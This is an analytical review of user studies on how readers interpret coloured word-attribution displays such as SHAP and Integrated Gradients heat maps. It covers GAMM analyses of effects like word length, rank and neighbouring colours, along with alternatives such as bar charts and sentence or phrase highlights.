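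None of these studies tests whether a word's length or its dependency relation predicts agreement with human rationales. Schuff and colleagues examined dependency relations, but as an influence on how people rate words in a coloured display. The closest study of rationales, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), found that agreement between people and language models that name their own evidence depends heavily on the length of the text and the difficulty of the task. It also found that attribution methods emphasised structural and formatting tokens, but those methods were layer-wise relevance propagation and Gradient × Input, not SHAP.

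A direct test would measure whether, among the words people marked, SHAP is more likely to select nouns than verbs, long words than short ones, or subjects than numerical modifiers. It would also need to measure how often SHAP selects the same kinds of words when nobody has marked them. Otherwise, a method that selected every noun would appear to agree perfectly with people about nouns.

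## How readers rate words in a coloured display

Schuff and colleagues tested how word length, dependency relation and seven other factors besides colour affected perceived importance rather than human rationales. Colour had by far the largest effect on participants' ratings, but the effects of several other factors appeared in more than one study.

### The rating task

The first study used 150 short sentences from English online reviews. Each word had a red background, with a stronger red for a higher score. Participants rated a word's importance to the model from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important") and could add a comment.

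Fifty crowdworkers rated one randomly chosen word in each of the 150 sentences, which gave 7,500 ratings. The researchers asked about only one word per sentence so that one answer wouldn't influence the next about the same sentence. Each participant saw the sentences in a different random order. The researchers included three trap sentences to check whether people were paying attention, and replaced one worker who failed all three.

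Two details of the set-up matter for the results. The text was in a monospaced font, where every character has the same width, so a nine-letter word had three times the coloured area of a three-letter word. The researchers left out a practice round because they wanted to see whether people's ratings changed as they gained experience.

### Random colours

In this study and in a German one that followed it, the scores were random numbers, generated separately for each participant. One person might see "terrible" in deep red and "the" in a very pale shade, while another might see the opposite.

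A real sentiment model would nearly always make "terrible" dark. If people then gave it a 6, the researchers could not easily tell whether the rating was a response to the colour or to the word. When colours are random, every kind of word gets every shade about equally often. If people still rate long words above short ones of the same shade, the difference must come from the readers or the display, because no model produced the colours.

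This also avoids the need for a correct answer. Nobody can say whether a medium red should be a 4 or a 5, but the researchers only had to assume that two words of the same shade should get the same rating.

But random colours look odd. After seeing deep red on "the" and on full stops many times, participants might trust the colours less and rely more on their own sense of what matters. A third study therefore used real attribution scores from Integrated Gradients applied to a sentiment classifier.

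### A hidden scale with thresholds

Schuff and colleagues analysed the ratings with an ordinal GAMM (generalized additive mixed model), a type of regression. It is more complex than averaging the ratings for long and short words, but it deals with three problems that averaging does not. The step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same to people as the step from 6 to 7. Some people give higher ratings overall than others. And the effect of a factor such as word length may not follow a straight line.

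In the model, each rating comes from a hidden score that can take any value, and thresholds divide the hidden scale into ratings. In an invented example with only three possible ratings and thresholds at 2 and 4, a hidden score below 2 means "low", one between 2 and 4 means "medium", and one above 4 means "high". Two people, Ana and Ben, rate two words of the same shade. Ana tends to give high ratings, which adds 0.7 to her hidden scores, and Ben tends to give low ones, which subtracts 0.9 from his.

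| Word | From colour | From word length | Ana (+0.7) | Ben (−0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fab | 3.0 | −0.3 | 3.4, medium | 1.8, low |
| fantastic | 3.0 | +0.5 | 4.2, high | 2.6, medium |

Ana and Ben disagree about both words, but each rates "fantastic" one step higher than "fab". With thousands of ratings like these, the GAMM can separate the differences between people from the effect of word length. Without the participant effects, long words would seem to get higher ratings if Ana, who rates higher than Ben, happened to rate more of them.

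In simplified notation, the hidden score is

$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + \dots + c + d + u + v \cdot \text{colour}$$

- $\eta$ is the hidden score.
- Each $f$ is a curve for one numerical factor. The data determine its shape.
- $c$ and $d$ are fixed amounts for the word's capitalization and its dependency relation.
- $u$ is the participant's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and $v$ is how much more or less strongly than average the participant reacts to colour.

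The full model has similar terms for individual sentences. It also includes a term for every pair of numerical factors, so the effect of word length, for example, can differ between pale and dark words. The fitted model gives a probability for each of the seven ratings.

A curve that is free to bend can follow random noise, so the fitting procedure flattens it unless the data clearly support a bend. The effective degrees of freedom describe the shape of the fitted curve, with a value close to 0 for a flat line, about 1 for a straight slope, and higher for a curve that bends. In the first study, the value was 2.54 for word length, 1.09 for display index (how far a participant had got in the sequence of sentences) and 0.0005 for word position, so a word's place in its sentence made no visible difference.

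The results also justify including participant effects in the model. The terms for participants' general tendencies used 48.1 of a possible 49 degrees of freedom, so practically every person required a separate level. The corresponding term for sentences used almost none.

### Which factors affected the ratings

The German study collected 3,750 ratings from 25 participants. It used longer sentences, and the model's supposed task was fact checking instead of sentiment. In the third study, 60 new participants gave 9,000 ratings on English review sentences across three kinds of display. The table includes only the 3,000 ratings for the ordinary heat map. The numbers in brackets are p-values, and "yes" means the p-value is below 0.05.

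| Factor | English sentiment, random scores | German fact checking, random scores | English sentiment, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) |
| Word length | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) |
| Sentence length | yes (0.0001) | yes (0.0003) | no (0.23) |
| Display index | yes (0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) | no (0.26) |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | yes (<0.0001) | no (0.70) | yes (0.0002) |
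| Sentiment of the word | yes (0.0065) | not tested | no (0.063) |
| Word frequency | no (0.11) | no (0.28) | yes (<0.0001) |
| Word position | no (0.79) | yes (0.0002) | no (0.98) |
| Capitalization | no (0.16) | yes (0.0005) | no (0.43) |
| Dependency relation | no (0.24) | yes (<0.0001) | no (0.34) |

Apart from colour, only word length was significant in all three studies. The table has 26 tests of factors other than colour, so one or two would probably be significant by chance, but most of the significant p-values are far too small for chance to explain. A non-significant result in the third column is the weakest evidence that a factor has no effect, because that column rests on fewer than half as many ratings as the first. Sentiment, for example, only just missed the cut-off there.

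None of this shows how large the effects are. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, reprints the curves with readable scales, so they can be compared with the thresholds between ratings. In the first study, neighbouring thresholds are about two units apart on the hidden scale. The curve for colour covers roughly ten units, enough to move a word across most of the seven ratings. The curves for word length, sentence length, display index, sentiment and rank each cover at most about one unit, or half a rating step.

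Length alone will therefore not make readers rate a pale word as highly as a dark one. But if two words have similar shades, their length or the sentences around them could easily determine which one a reader thinks was more important. These effects can also add up, for instance when a medium-length word with strong sentiment appears in a very short sentence.

### Longer words have more colour

In English, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, they rose up to about 15 characters and then levelled off. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the German curve differs because German words are longer and often compounds. They attribute the rise in ratings to the larger coloured area of longer words.

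The fall after eight characters doesn't fit this explanation well, because a 12-letter word has more colour than an eight-letter one. Long words are probably rare in short reviews, so the curve may be less reliable there. The drop for long words also became stronger until about the 55th sentence and then weakened, which the researchers can't fully explain.

Word length is also related to meaning. Many short words are articles and prepositions, while longer ones tend to be nouns and adjectives, which readers may think matter more. The GAMM allows for word frequency, sentiment and grammatical role, but it can't rule out every difference in meaning. The bar charts in the third study are better evidence for the area explanation. They used the same space for every word's score, and the effect of word length disappeared. If people had rated long words higher because of their meaning, the effect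 should have appeared in the bar charts too.

### Readers compare the colours in a sentence

Schuff and colleagues ranked the words in each sentence by score, from darkest to palest, and divided each rank by the sentence length, so the palest word always has a rank of 1. In both English studies, words of the same shade got lower ratings when other words in the sentence were darker, so readers evidently judge shades partly against each other.

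Some participants commented that they rated words by comparing their shades. One gave "Absolutely" in "Absolutely amazing job!" a 3 because it seemed to have the third darkest of four shades. Another gave "Best" a 2 because the other words were in deeper reds.

Comparison between words could also explain why ratings were lower in longer sentences. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a word has a score of 0.7. It would be the darkest word in a three-word sentence about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), but in a ten-word sentence only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Schuff and colleagues similarly suggest that longer sentences show a wider range of colours, and that readers hold back their highest ratings because they don't know what the maximum looks like.

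Relative judgement has the best support of the proposed causes. In the first study, the shades of the surrounding words were random, so chance determined whether a given shade was the darkest in a sentence or the third darkest. This makes the study as good as a deliberate experiment on rank. The German study found no effect of rank, perhaps because all the shades in a longer sentence are harder to compare, but no one has tested that.

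There was less support for the idea that readers compare shades because they lack a fixed reference point. Rank also affected the ratings of bars, even though bars have a visible top and bottom to serve as reference points.

Some participants also treated very pale red as no colour. One rated a symbol 1 because it had "no color code", and another guessed that the model hadn't noticed a surname. But a faint tint represents a low score rather than none. A developer who wants to show that several words each had a small influence should expect some readers to miss it.

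### Ratings rise over time

In the first study, people's ratings increased almost in a straight line from the first sentence to the last. Each participant saw the sentences in a different order, so the increase can't be due to more striking sentences at the end. In the German study, ratings levelled off about halfway through.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that people rate cautiously at first, to leave room for stronger colours later, and adjust once they know the range. The German sentences were longer, so participants would have seen more coloured words by the same point and adjusted sooner. One participant in the English study wrote, "Now I understand the range of red colors better," which fits this account.

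This is still a conjecture. None of the studies tested it by giving some participants a practice round or showing them the full colour range in advance. People might also just give higher ratings as they get used to the task. Whatever the cause, someone who has seen ten explanations may rate the same shade as slightly less important than someone who has seen a hundred.

### Readers' own opinions

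Words with strong sentiment got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade. Ratings were lowest for slightly positive words and rose as sentiment moved in either direction from there. Schuff and colleagues explain this as attribute substitution, meaning that participants' ratings partly reflected which words they would have used themselves.

One participant gave the full stop in "Room was amazing." a 3 and explained that it was unclear why a full stop would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". The comments from the German study contain similar cases.

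Comments like this show that some people mixed their own views into their ratings, but they don't show that this caused the overall effect of sentiment. Participants may instead have expected a sentiment model to rely on words with strong sentiment, which is a sensible guess about models rather than a confusion of the model with themselves. Both explanations predict the same curve. To tell them apart, researchers could ask participants to mark the words they would rely on themselves and the words they expect a model to rely on, then see which marks better predict their ratings of the colours.

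The evidence for the effect itself is also weaker than for word length. Only the two English studies tested it, and it was significant in only one.

### Grammar, capitals and position in German

Capitalization, dependency relation and word position were significant only in the German study. The thresholds between ratings in that study are about 1.7 units apart on average, so the table also gives each estimate as a fraction of that distance. The estimates compare capitalized words with lower-case words, and each dependency relation with punctuation.

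| Type of word | Effect on hidden score | Standard error | Rating steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | +1.91 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| First letter capital | +0.41 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Temporal modifier, such as "today" | +1.70 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Numerical modifier, such as "one" | +1.39 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Placeholder, such as "there" in "there is" | −1.01 | 0.46 | −0.6 |
| Verb of a clause that modifies a noun | −1.22 | 0.64 | −0.7 |

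Some of these effects are larger than those in the English study, but several are very uncertain. The standard error for words in capitals is half the size of the estimate, probably because there were few such words. With 33 dependency relations compared with punctuation, one or two would probably differ significantly by chance. Seven did, but only the result for numerical modifiers (p = 0.0001) would remain significant after a strict correction for 33 tests.

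Schuff and colleagues suggest that grammar mattered more in this study because numbers and times are important for checking facts. If so, this is another case of readers using their own judgement. Schuff and colleagues also think that capitals had a more visible effect because German capitalizes all nouns. But the German study changed the language, the task, the participants and the sentences at once, so we can't tell from its results which change was responsible. Jacovi and colleagues later found effects of capitalization and dependency relation in English fact checking, which suggests that language is not the whole explanation.

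The researchers expected that people might notice words near the middle of a sentence more, because eye-tracking studies show that people tend to look at the centre of a picture. Word position had no effect in either of the English studies with an ordinary heat map, so this idea has little support so far.

### Replacing colours with bars

The third study compared the ordinary heat map with two alternatives. Each of its 60 participants saw 50 sentences in each display, and the order of the displays varied between participants.

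One alternative was a bar chart in which the height of each word's bar showed its score. The bars were separate from the text and equally wide, so a word's length did not affect the size of its bar. Each bar also had a fixed top and bottom that stood for scores of 1 and 0.

The curve for word length bent clearly with the heat map but was practically flat with bars, where its effective degrees of freedom dropped from 1.77 to 0.0009. Higher scores still led to higher ratings in much the same way, so people could read the bars about as well as the colours. Ratings were lower overall with bars, by 0.60 on the hidden scale, or about 0.4 of a rating step.

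### Correcting the colours

The other alternative kept the heat map but changed the shades to cancel out the expected misreadings. It used the GAMM from the first study to predict how important each word would look. For every word, the software calculated a bias

$$b = u(s_{\text{new}}, x) - u(s_{\text{old}}, x_{\text{ref}})$$

- $u$ is the hidden score that the GAMM predicts, averaged over all 7,500 combinations of participants and sentences in the first study.
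- $s_{\text{old}}$ is the word's original attribution score, and $s_{\text{new}}$ is the adjusted score that the software is currently trying.
- $x$ describes the word and its context, including its length, its sentiment and the length of its sentence.
- $x_{\text{ref}}$ describes a reference word, which serves as the standard for all the others.

Suppose a word has a score of 0.6 and the GAMM predicts a hidden score of 6.3 for it, but only 5.8 for the reference word with the same score (these numbers are also invented). The bias is then +0.5, so the word would look too important, and the software makes it slightly paler. Changing one word's shade can change the ranks of the others, so the software goes through the sentence repeatedly, in smaller and smaller steps. In the examples, it removed 95% of the predicted bias in "Great people!" and 84% in "I remain unhappy." These percentages come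 from the same model that made the corrections, so they don't show what people will see.

To choose the reference, the researchers generated 10,001 random combinations of properties, predicted how important each would look at a score of 0.5, and took the one with the median prediction. It was a word of 24.6 characters in a sentence of 4.1 words. They point out that the reference is arbitrary and only has to be neutral, but it may not have been. They had excluded words of 20 or more characters before fitting the GAMM, so its prediction for such a long word is an extrapolation. People rated words in the corrected display 1.11 units higher overall, about 0.7 of a rating step, which could mean that the reference made the software darken too many words.

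The next table shows which factors had a significant effect in each display.

| Factor | Heat map | Bar chart | Corrected heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes (<0.0001) | no (0.38) | yes (0.021) |
| Display index | no (0.26) | yes (0.025) | no (0.64) |
| Sentence length | no (0.23) | no (0.90) | yes (<0.0001) |
| Rank | yes (0.0002) | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) |
| Sentiment | no (0.063) | no (0.051) | yes (0.0020) |
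| Word frequency | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) |
| Word position | no (0.98) | yes (0.017) | no (0.96) |
| Capitalization | no (0.43) | no (0.45) | yes (0.025) |
| Dependency relation | no (0.34) | no (0.58) | no (0.20) |

Schuff and colleagues count the correction as a success for display index, because the curve became flat. But the effect of display index wasn't significant in this study's ordinary heat map either, so there was little for the correction to remove. For word length, the correction replaced the original effect with a different one that they describe as equally distorting. Six factors besides colour were significant in the corrected display, compared with three in the ordinary heat map.

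A possible reason is that the software corrected for misreadings that these readers weren't making. It darkened words in long sentences, for example, because people in the first study had rated such words too low. The people who saw the ordinary heat map in the third study showed no clear sign of doing so, so the darker shades could have created an effect of sentence length instead of cancelling one. Correcting the colours also means that two words with the same score can appear in different shades, so a reader who takes the colours literally will be wrong about the scores.

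The case for bars is stronger, but rank and word frequency still affected the ratings. Display index became significant, although the curves for bars and the heat map did not differ significantly in a direct comparison.

### Whether a better display helps people predict the model

Schuff discusses these studies under the heading "Heatmaps Considered Harmful", a rather strong description of effects of around half a rating step. In a later experiment in the same dissertation, two hundred people tried to predict a sentiment classifier's answers after seeing it with a heat map, with bars or with no explanation. The type of display had no significant effect on how many answers they predicted correctly.

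People found the system more predictable with heat maps than with bars, although they were no better at predicting it. Random noise in the classifier made their predictions worse but did not make the system seem less predictable to them.

Schuff suspects that bars may have made people underestimate the scores. Newman and Scholl (2012) described a related bias in charts of averages: people think a value below the top of a bar is more likely than one the same distance above it. Schuff therefore recommends cumulative bars, which fill the space above the bar with a second colour so that every word has a full-height column. This recommendation is based on Kang and colleagues (2021), who found that such bars can reduce bias.

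## What happens when the colours show SHAP values

None of those displays showed SHAP values. Jacovi and colleagues repeated the rating task twice, once with random scores and once with real SHAP values. They also added a test of whether the colour of one word changes how people rate the word beside it.

### A fact checker and 150 Wikipedia sentences

Jacovi and colleagues took the sentences from Wikipedia because encyclopedia text is full of names and fixed expressions. They told participants that a model was classifying each sentence as a fact or not. As in the earlier studies, each person rated one randomly chosen word per sentence on a scale from 1 to 7.

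The SHAP values explained the outputs of BART-large-MNLI, a language model trained for natural language inference. Developers can use such a model as a general classifier by giving it the text as the premise and a label as the hypothesis. Jacovi and colleagues don't report how well the model recognised false statements or which version of SHAP they used.

The largest SHAP value in the data was 0.405, so the researchers divided every value by that number to use the full range of colour. A word with a SHAP value of 0.2 therefore had about half the maximum colour strength. The same shade meant the same SHAP value in all 150 sentences, whereas SHAP's own plotting function normally rescales each sentence separately.

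Of the 76 people who saw random scores, 64 passed all three attention checks. All 36 people who saw SHAP values passed. That gives at most 9,600 ratings for random scores and 5,400 for SHAP. The analysis left out the first and last words of sentences, because they lack a neighbour on one side, as well as very long words and implausibly fast answers. Jacovi and colleagues report 9,489 final ratings, which must refer to the random scores. Even then the figure is puzzling, because the exclusions they list would leave only about 8,300.

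### Which factors mattered

They analysed both sets of ratings with a GAMM like the one in the earlier studies. The table gives the F statistic for each factor, with its p-value in brackets.

| Factor | Random scores | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 580.89 (<0.0001) | 18.85 (<0.0001) |
| Display index | 22.02 (<0.0001) | 6.45 (<0.0001) |
| Word length | 16.44 (<0.0001) | 4.43 (<0.0001) |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | 0.37 (0.115) | 1.99 (0.002) |
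| Word position | 0.18 (0.177) | 0.12 (0.19) |
| Sentence length | 0.00 (0.425) | 0.00 (0.98) |
| Word frequency | 0.00 (0.844) | 0.00 (0.64) |
| Capitalization | 3.15 (0.042) | 0.35 (0.71) |
| Dependency relation | 2.92 (<0.0001) | probably misprinted |

Schuff and colleagues had tested nine factors besides colour. With SHAP values, display index, word length and rank were clearly significant, and four others were not. The result for dependency relation is unclear, and neither table has a row for sentiment.

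Word length affected the ratings in every heat map that showed uncorrected scores, whether they were random, from Integrated Gradients or from SHAP, which makes it the most consistent of the distortions. But the table shows only that length had an effect. Jacovi and colleagues don't plot how the ratings changed with length, so their results don't confirm that longer words got higher ratings here too.

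Rank had an effect with SHAP scores but not with random scores. It had no effect with the random scores of the German study either. A SHAP display usually has one or two dark words that stand out, so its ranking may be easier to see than that of many random shades. This is only a guess. Another possible explanation is that the new GAMM also has terms for the colours of neighbouring words, which could account for some of the comparison between words that rank measured before.

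### SHAP displays are mostly pale

Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a quarter of the words score above 0.75. SHAP values bunch near zero, which their formula makes likely.

One sentence in the study, which describes a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO", has 15 words. The maximum SHAP value of 0.405 suggests that SHAP explains a probability. If so, the scores must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which can't be more than 1. The average score is then at most 1/15, or 0.067. Dividing that by 0.405 gives 0.16 on the colour scale, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores. A word needs a SHAP value of about 0.30 to reach 0.75 on that scale. A sentence can have at most three such words unless negative scores offset them, and most sentences probably had none.

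(Negative scores raise a problem of their own. The displayed scores start at 0, and Jacovi and colleagues don't explain what they did with words that counted against the label.)

Participants in the SHAP group therefore mostly rated faint colours. Some people in the first English study had treated very pale words as uncoloured. Doing so would matter much more here, because it would affect most of the words in a sentence.

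Unlike random scores, SHAP values also depend on each other. The scores for "New" and "York" come from the same model processing the same phrase, so one word's colour can help predict the other's. If Partition SHAP stops before splitting the phrase, both words get the same score.

### Why a smaller F doesn't mean a weaker effect

The F for colour is 31 times smaller with SHAP than with random scores. It would be easy to conclude that people largely ignored the SHAP colours, but F measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, which isn't the same as its size. For an effect that follows a straight line, it is roughly

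$$F \approx \frac{N\,\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\sigma^2}$$

- $N$ is the number of ratings.
- $\beta$ is the slope, meaning how much the hidden score rises when the factor rises by one unit. This is the size of the effect.
- $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the factor, a measure of how widely its values are spread.
- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ratings that the model can't explain.

Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.083. If the scores were bunched, with nine words in ten at 0.05 and the tenth at 0.5, the variance would be 0.018. With 9,600 ratings in one experiment and 5,400 in the other, F would be about eight times smaller for the bunched scores, even if people reacted to colour in the same way.

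F fell much less for the other factors than for colour, which supports the explanation that the narrow range of SHAP values caused a good part of colour's fall. Display index runs from 1 to 150 in both experiments, so its spread is the same, and its F fell by a factor of only 3.4. For word length, the factor was 3.7.

But people may also have reacted less to the colours. The published plots compare words with scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The darker word's hidden score was between 5 and 6.5 units higher with random scores, depending on its left neighbour, and between 1 and 4.5 units higher with SHAP values, depending on its right neighbour. This is a better comparison than F because it measures the size of the effect, but it is shaky because so few words in the SHAP display can have had a score near 0.75.

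### Two problems in the SHAP table

Jacovi and colleagues write that they reproduced the effects of word length, display index, capitalization and dependency relation with both kinds of score. Their SHAP table supports this only for word length and display index.

For capitalization, the p-value with SHAP is 0.71, far from significant. Capitalization has two degrees of freedom, so with thousands of ratings its p-value should be close to $e^{-F}$. The table gives an F of 0.35, and $e^{-0.35}$ is 0.70, which matches the reported p-value within rounding, so a typing error in either number is unlikely. The evidence for an effect of capitalization is weak even with random scores, where the p-value is 0.042 in the main analysis and 0.039 or 0.049 in two variants.

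The problem with dependency relation is harder to see. These are the reference degrees of freedom and F values for three rows of the two tables:

| Row | Random scores (64 people) | SHAP values (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's general tendency | 63, F = 30,911.89 | 35, F = 14,185.28 |
| Participant's reaction to colour | 64, F = 16,760.88 | 64, F = 16,760.88 |
| Dependency relation | 35, F = 2.92 | 36, F = 8,468.22 |

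The middle row is identical to two decimal places in both experiments. That can't be right, because the reference value for this row should match the number of people, and the SHAP group had 36. The 36 appears one row lower, next to dependency relation, with an F thousands of times larger than in the other experiment. That row also gives effective degrees of freedom of 34.59, but a fixed factor such as dependency relation should have a whole number.

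The most likely explanation is that the row labelled "dependency relation" contains the result for participants' reactions to colour, and that the row above it was copied from the other experiment. This is an inference from the pattern of numbers. If it is correct, the table omits the real result for dependency relation with SHAP values, and no published figure supports the claim that grammar affected the ratings.

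The preprint of Jacovi and colleagues has the same table and claim about capitalization as the conference version, and Schuff repeats both in his dissertation. The researchers have released their data and analysis code, so refitting the model could settle both points. Until someone refits it, the evidence that capitals and grammar affect readers of English fact-checking displays comes only from random colours.

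### How the colour of "New" changes the rating of "York"

"York" means something different after "New" than it does alone, and readers may judge its colour in context too. Suppose "York" is medium red. If people rate it higher when "New" is dark than when "New" is pale, Jacovi and colleagues call the effect assimilation. They call it contrast if a dark "since" on the other side makes "York" look pale by comparison and people rate it lower.

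They expected the result to depend on whether the two words belong together, so they needed a rule for deciding which pairs form a chunk. Their rule has two parts. The words must be joined directly in the grammatical tree of the sentence, and the pair must rank in the top eighth on a statistic called $\varphi^2$, calculated from seven million Wikipedia sentences:

$$\varphi^2 = \frac{(p_{12} - p_1 p_2)^2}{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

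Here $p_1$ is the share of word pairs that begin with the first word, $p_2$ is the share that end with the second, and $p_{12}$ is the share that do both. In an invented example of a million word pairs, "ice" comes first in 200, "hockey" comes second in 100, and "ice hockey" occurs 80 times, so $\varphi^2$ is 0.32. "Of" comes first in 30,000 pairs, "the" comes second in 60,000, and "of the" occurs 8,000 times, so $\varphi^2$ is only 0.02. "Ice hockey" scores higher, even though "of the" is a hundred times more common, because "ice" and "hockey" predict each other far better.

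Both parts of the rule are necessary. The pairs with the highest $\varphi^2$ include "has been" and "footballer who", which few readers would call phrases. If the rule used only grammar, it would accept "the city" and "a retired".

The GAMM then estimated four effects, one each for left and right neighbours inside and outside a chunk. Each effect could vary with the word's score and with the difference between that score and the neighbour's.

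| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Left, outside a chunk | 1.50 (0.002) | 0.00 (0.37) |
| Left, inside a chunk | 0.51 (0.038) | 0.00 (0.49) |
| Right, outside a chunk | 0.47 (0.049) | 0.20 (0.06) |
| Right, inside a chunk | 0.00 (0.578) | 1.09 (0.01) |

With random scores, the results match the "New York" example. A left neighbour in the same chunk pulled the rating towards its colour if the rated word had a medium score (0.25 to 0.75). Neighbours outside the chunk, on either side, pushed the rating away from their colour.

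With SHAP values, the colour of a left neighbour no longer had a detectable effect, so a dark "New" didn't detectably change the rating of "York". Right neighbours within the same chunk had an effect instead. When "New" was pale, its rating moved towards the colour of "York", and when "New" was medium, its rating moved away from it.

### How much weight the neighbour effects can bear

The effects with random scores are small. In the published plots, they span about 0.3 units of the hidden scale for right neighbours outside a chunk, 0.6 for left neighbours outside, and 1 for left neighbours inside. The thresholds between ratings were about two units apart in the first English study. If the spacing is similar here, the largest effect is half a rating step at most. The effect with SHAP values spans about 2.5 units, more than a full step, but there are probably few ratings at its extremes.

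The best-supported result is that, for random scores, left neighbours outside a chunk have a contrast effect. Its p-value is 0.003 or lower in both published variants of the analysis. Assimilation inside a chunk is less certain, because its p-value rose from 0.038 to 0.082 when the researchers replaced $\varphi^2$ with a related statistic. They describe their findings as robust to such choices, which is true of the overall pattern but overstated for assimilation. They also show these checks only for random scores, so it is unknown whether the SHAP result would hold under a different definition of a chunk.

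Jacovi and colleagues say the SHAP experiment confirms that left and right neighbours have different effects. It does in a narrow sense, although the side that matters changed. They suggest that reading direction plays a role, but it can't alone explain the change of side because everyone in both groups read English from left to right.

They explain the change by saying that SHAP values depend on each other, whereas random scores don't. This seems plausible, and it also makes the SHAP result weaker evidence about readers. When colours are random, "York" is dark next to a pale "New" only by chance. SHAP values are fixed by the model and the sentence, so presumably all 36 people saw the same colours. If "York" happened to be the dark word in "New York", no one saw the pair the other way round. What looks like an effect of the neighbour's colour could then come from the particular phrases in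 which SHAP made the right-hand word dark.

To explain the psychology, the researchers draw on Förster and colleagues (2008), who found that people tend towards assimilation when they attend to the whole of something and towards contrast when they attend to its details. A phrase might encourage readers to take in the whole. This explanation fits the random scores well, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of neighbour produced both effects in the SHAP display. Neither experiment measured what readers were attending to.

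### Reading SHAP colours and agreeing with them

These ratings can't show whether SHAP highlights the words people would mark, because participants never marked any. If SHAP had made "in" the darkest word of "headquartered in New York" and everyone had rated it 7, those ratings would have counted as accurate readings of the colours.

Even if participants had marked words, these sentences would make a poor test of agreement. One states that the black-throated toucanet, a bird, lives in central Ecuador and western Bolivia. Most people don't know whether that is true and couldn't work it out from the words in the sentence.

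Jacovi and colleagues claim only a "proof of existence", meaning that context can influence readers in one common setting, with English text, crowdworkers and coloured words.

### Colouring whole sentences

If readers don't judge words separately, a display could show attributions for longer stretches of text. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations of text should continue to use single words. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) had already tried using sentences instead in *More Than Words*.

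There are two ways to give a sentence a SHAP score. The indirect way adds up the scores of its tokens. The direct way treats each sentence as one player and hides or shows it as a whole. The results can differ. Suppose a review has three words of praise in its first sentence and one in its second, and any one of the four is enough to raise the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.9. The Shapley formula gives each word 0.1, so the indirect scores are 0.3 and 0.1. With the direct method, either sentence alone is enough, so each gets 0.2. Depending on the method, a reader would see the first sentence as three times as important as the second or both as equally important, and the display doesn't show which method was used.

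The direct way needs far fewer runs of the model. Zafar and colleagues allowed 2,048 runs plus two for each sentence or token. A review with ten sentences has only 1,024 possible subsets, so this is enough to try them all. If the same review has 200 tokens, 2,448 runs cover almost none of the possible subsets. As this would suggest, when the researchers repeated the calculation ten times, the top-ranked sentences were more stable than the top-ranked tokens for all four language models and all three datasets. With the indirect way, sentences were often less stable than tokens.

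They also compared pairs of models that differed only in their random starting weights. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases, while the top quarter of tokens was never identical. The top quarter contains fewer sentences than tokens, and smaller sets are easier to match, as with phrases in the comparison of attribution methods. But in a review of eight sentences, two random choices of two sentences would be identical only about 4% of the time, so most of this agreement is not due to chance. On Wikipedia articles, the models agreed more on tokens than on sentences.

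### Whether sentence highlights help people

Zafar and colleagues then tested the highlights by asking crowdworkers to label film reviews as positive or negative, and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral in tone. One group saw plain text, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw highlighted sentences. Both kinds of highlighting covered about a tenth of the text. In their main account of the experiment, Zafar and colleagues don't specify whether the highlights came from SHAP or from Integrated Gradients.

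| Display | Correct labels, film reviews | Correct labels, Wikipedia | Average time, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 87% | 62% | 38 minutes |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 34 minutes |

Sentences did better than words on both tasks, but the differences in accuracy were not significant at the threshold of 0.017 that Zafar and colleagues had set to allow for several comparisons. The p-values were 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia, yet Zafar and colleagues describe sentences as significantly better. The average times suggest that each person labelled a whole batch of texts. If the tests treated every label as independent, these p-values are probably too low.

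The film review results are also a reason for caution about highlights in general. People who saw no highlights were the most accurate, and highlighted words lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when the task is hard, but the three groups did not differ significantly on the harder Wikipedia task.

This experiment measured whether people found the right label, not how important they thought a sentence was to the model, so it can't show whether larger units remove the distortions that Jacovi and colleagues found. Some distortions might well come back in another form, because a long sentence has a larger coloured area than a short one, just as a long word does. Sentence scores are also useless for one-sentence texts, like those in the fact-checking study, because the whole text would get a single colour.

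### Colouring phrases

Phrases are the obvious compromise. In 2022, Mosca, Demirtürk and colleagues presented GrammarSHAP, a "structure-aware" version of SHAP. Jacovi and colleagues mention it among the methods that might communicate importance better, but didn't test it with readers. Zafar and colleagues left phrases for later work.

A phrase score would suit "New York" well. If "New" has a score of 0.1 and "York" has 0.3, the display could show one block with a score of 0.4, and the reader wouldn't have to decide how much of York's colour belongs to "New". Partition SHAP already scores groups of tokens, but its groups can split a name, as with "Van" and "Damme" in the film review. Grouping tokens with a grammar-based tree would make this less likely.

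The designer would still have to decide what counts as a phrase. The best boundaries for a display are unclear, because the evidence for assimilation depended partly on how the researchers measured whether two words belong together. The designer would also have to choose between adding and averaging scores. This choice matters because an average would give "New York" only 0.2, less than "York" had alone. A fair test would show people the same SHAP values as separate words and as phrases, and check whether their ratings follow the phrase scores more closely.

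## Whether a mismatch comes from the reader, SHAP or the model

Suppose SHAP gives the full stop in "Lovely staff, tiny room." a score of +0.14 for the label "positive", and no reader would have picked it as important. The classifier may rely on full stops, which people don't treat as evidence. The SHAP score may misrepresent the full stop's effect. Or the score may be right, but readers may misread it when it is shown as a colour. More than one of these can be true.

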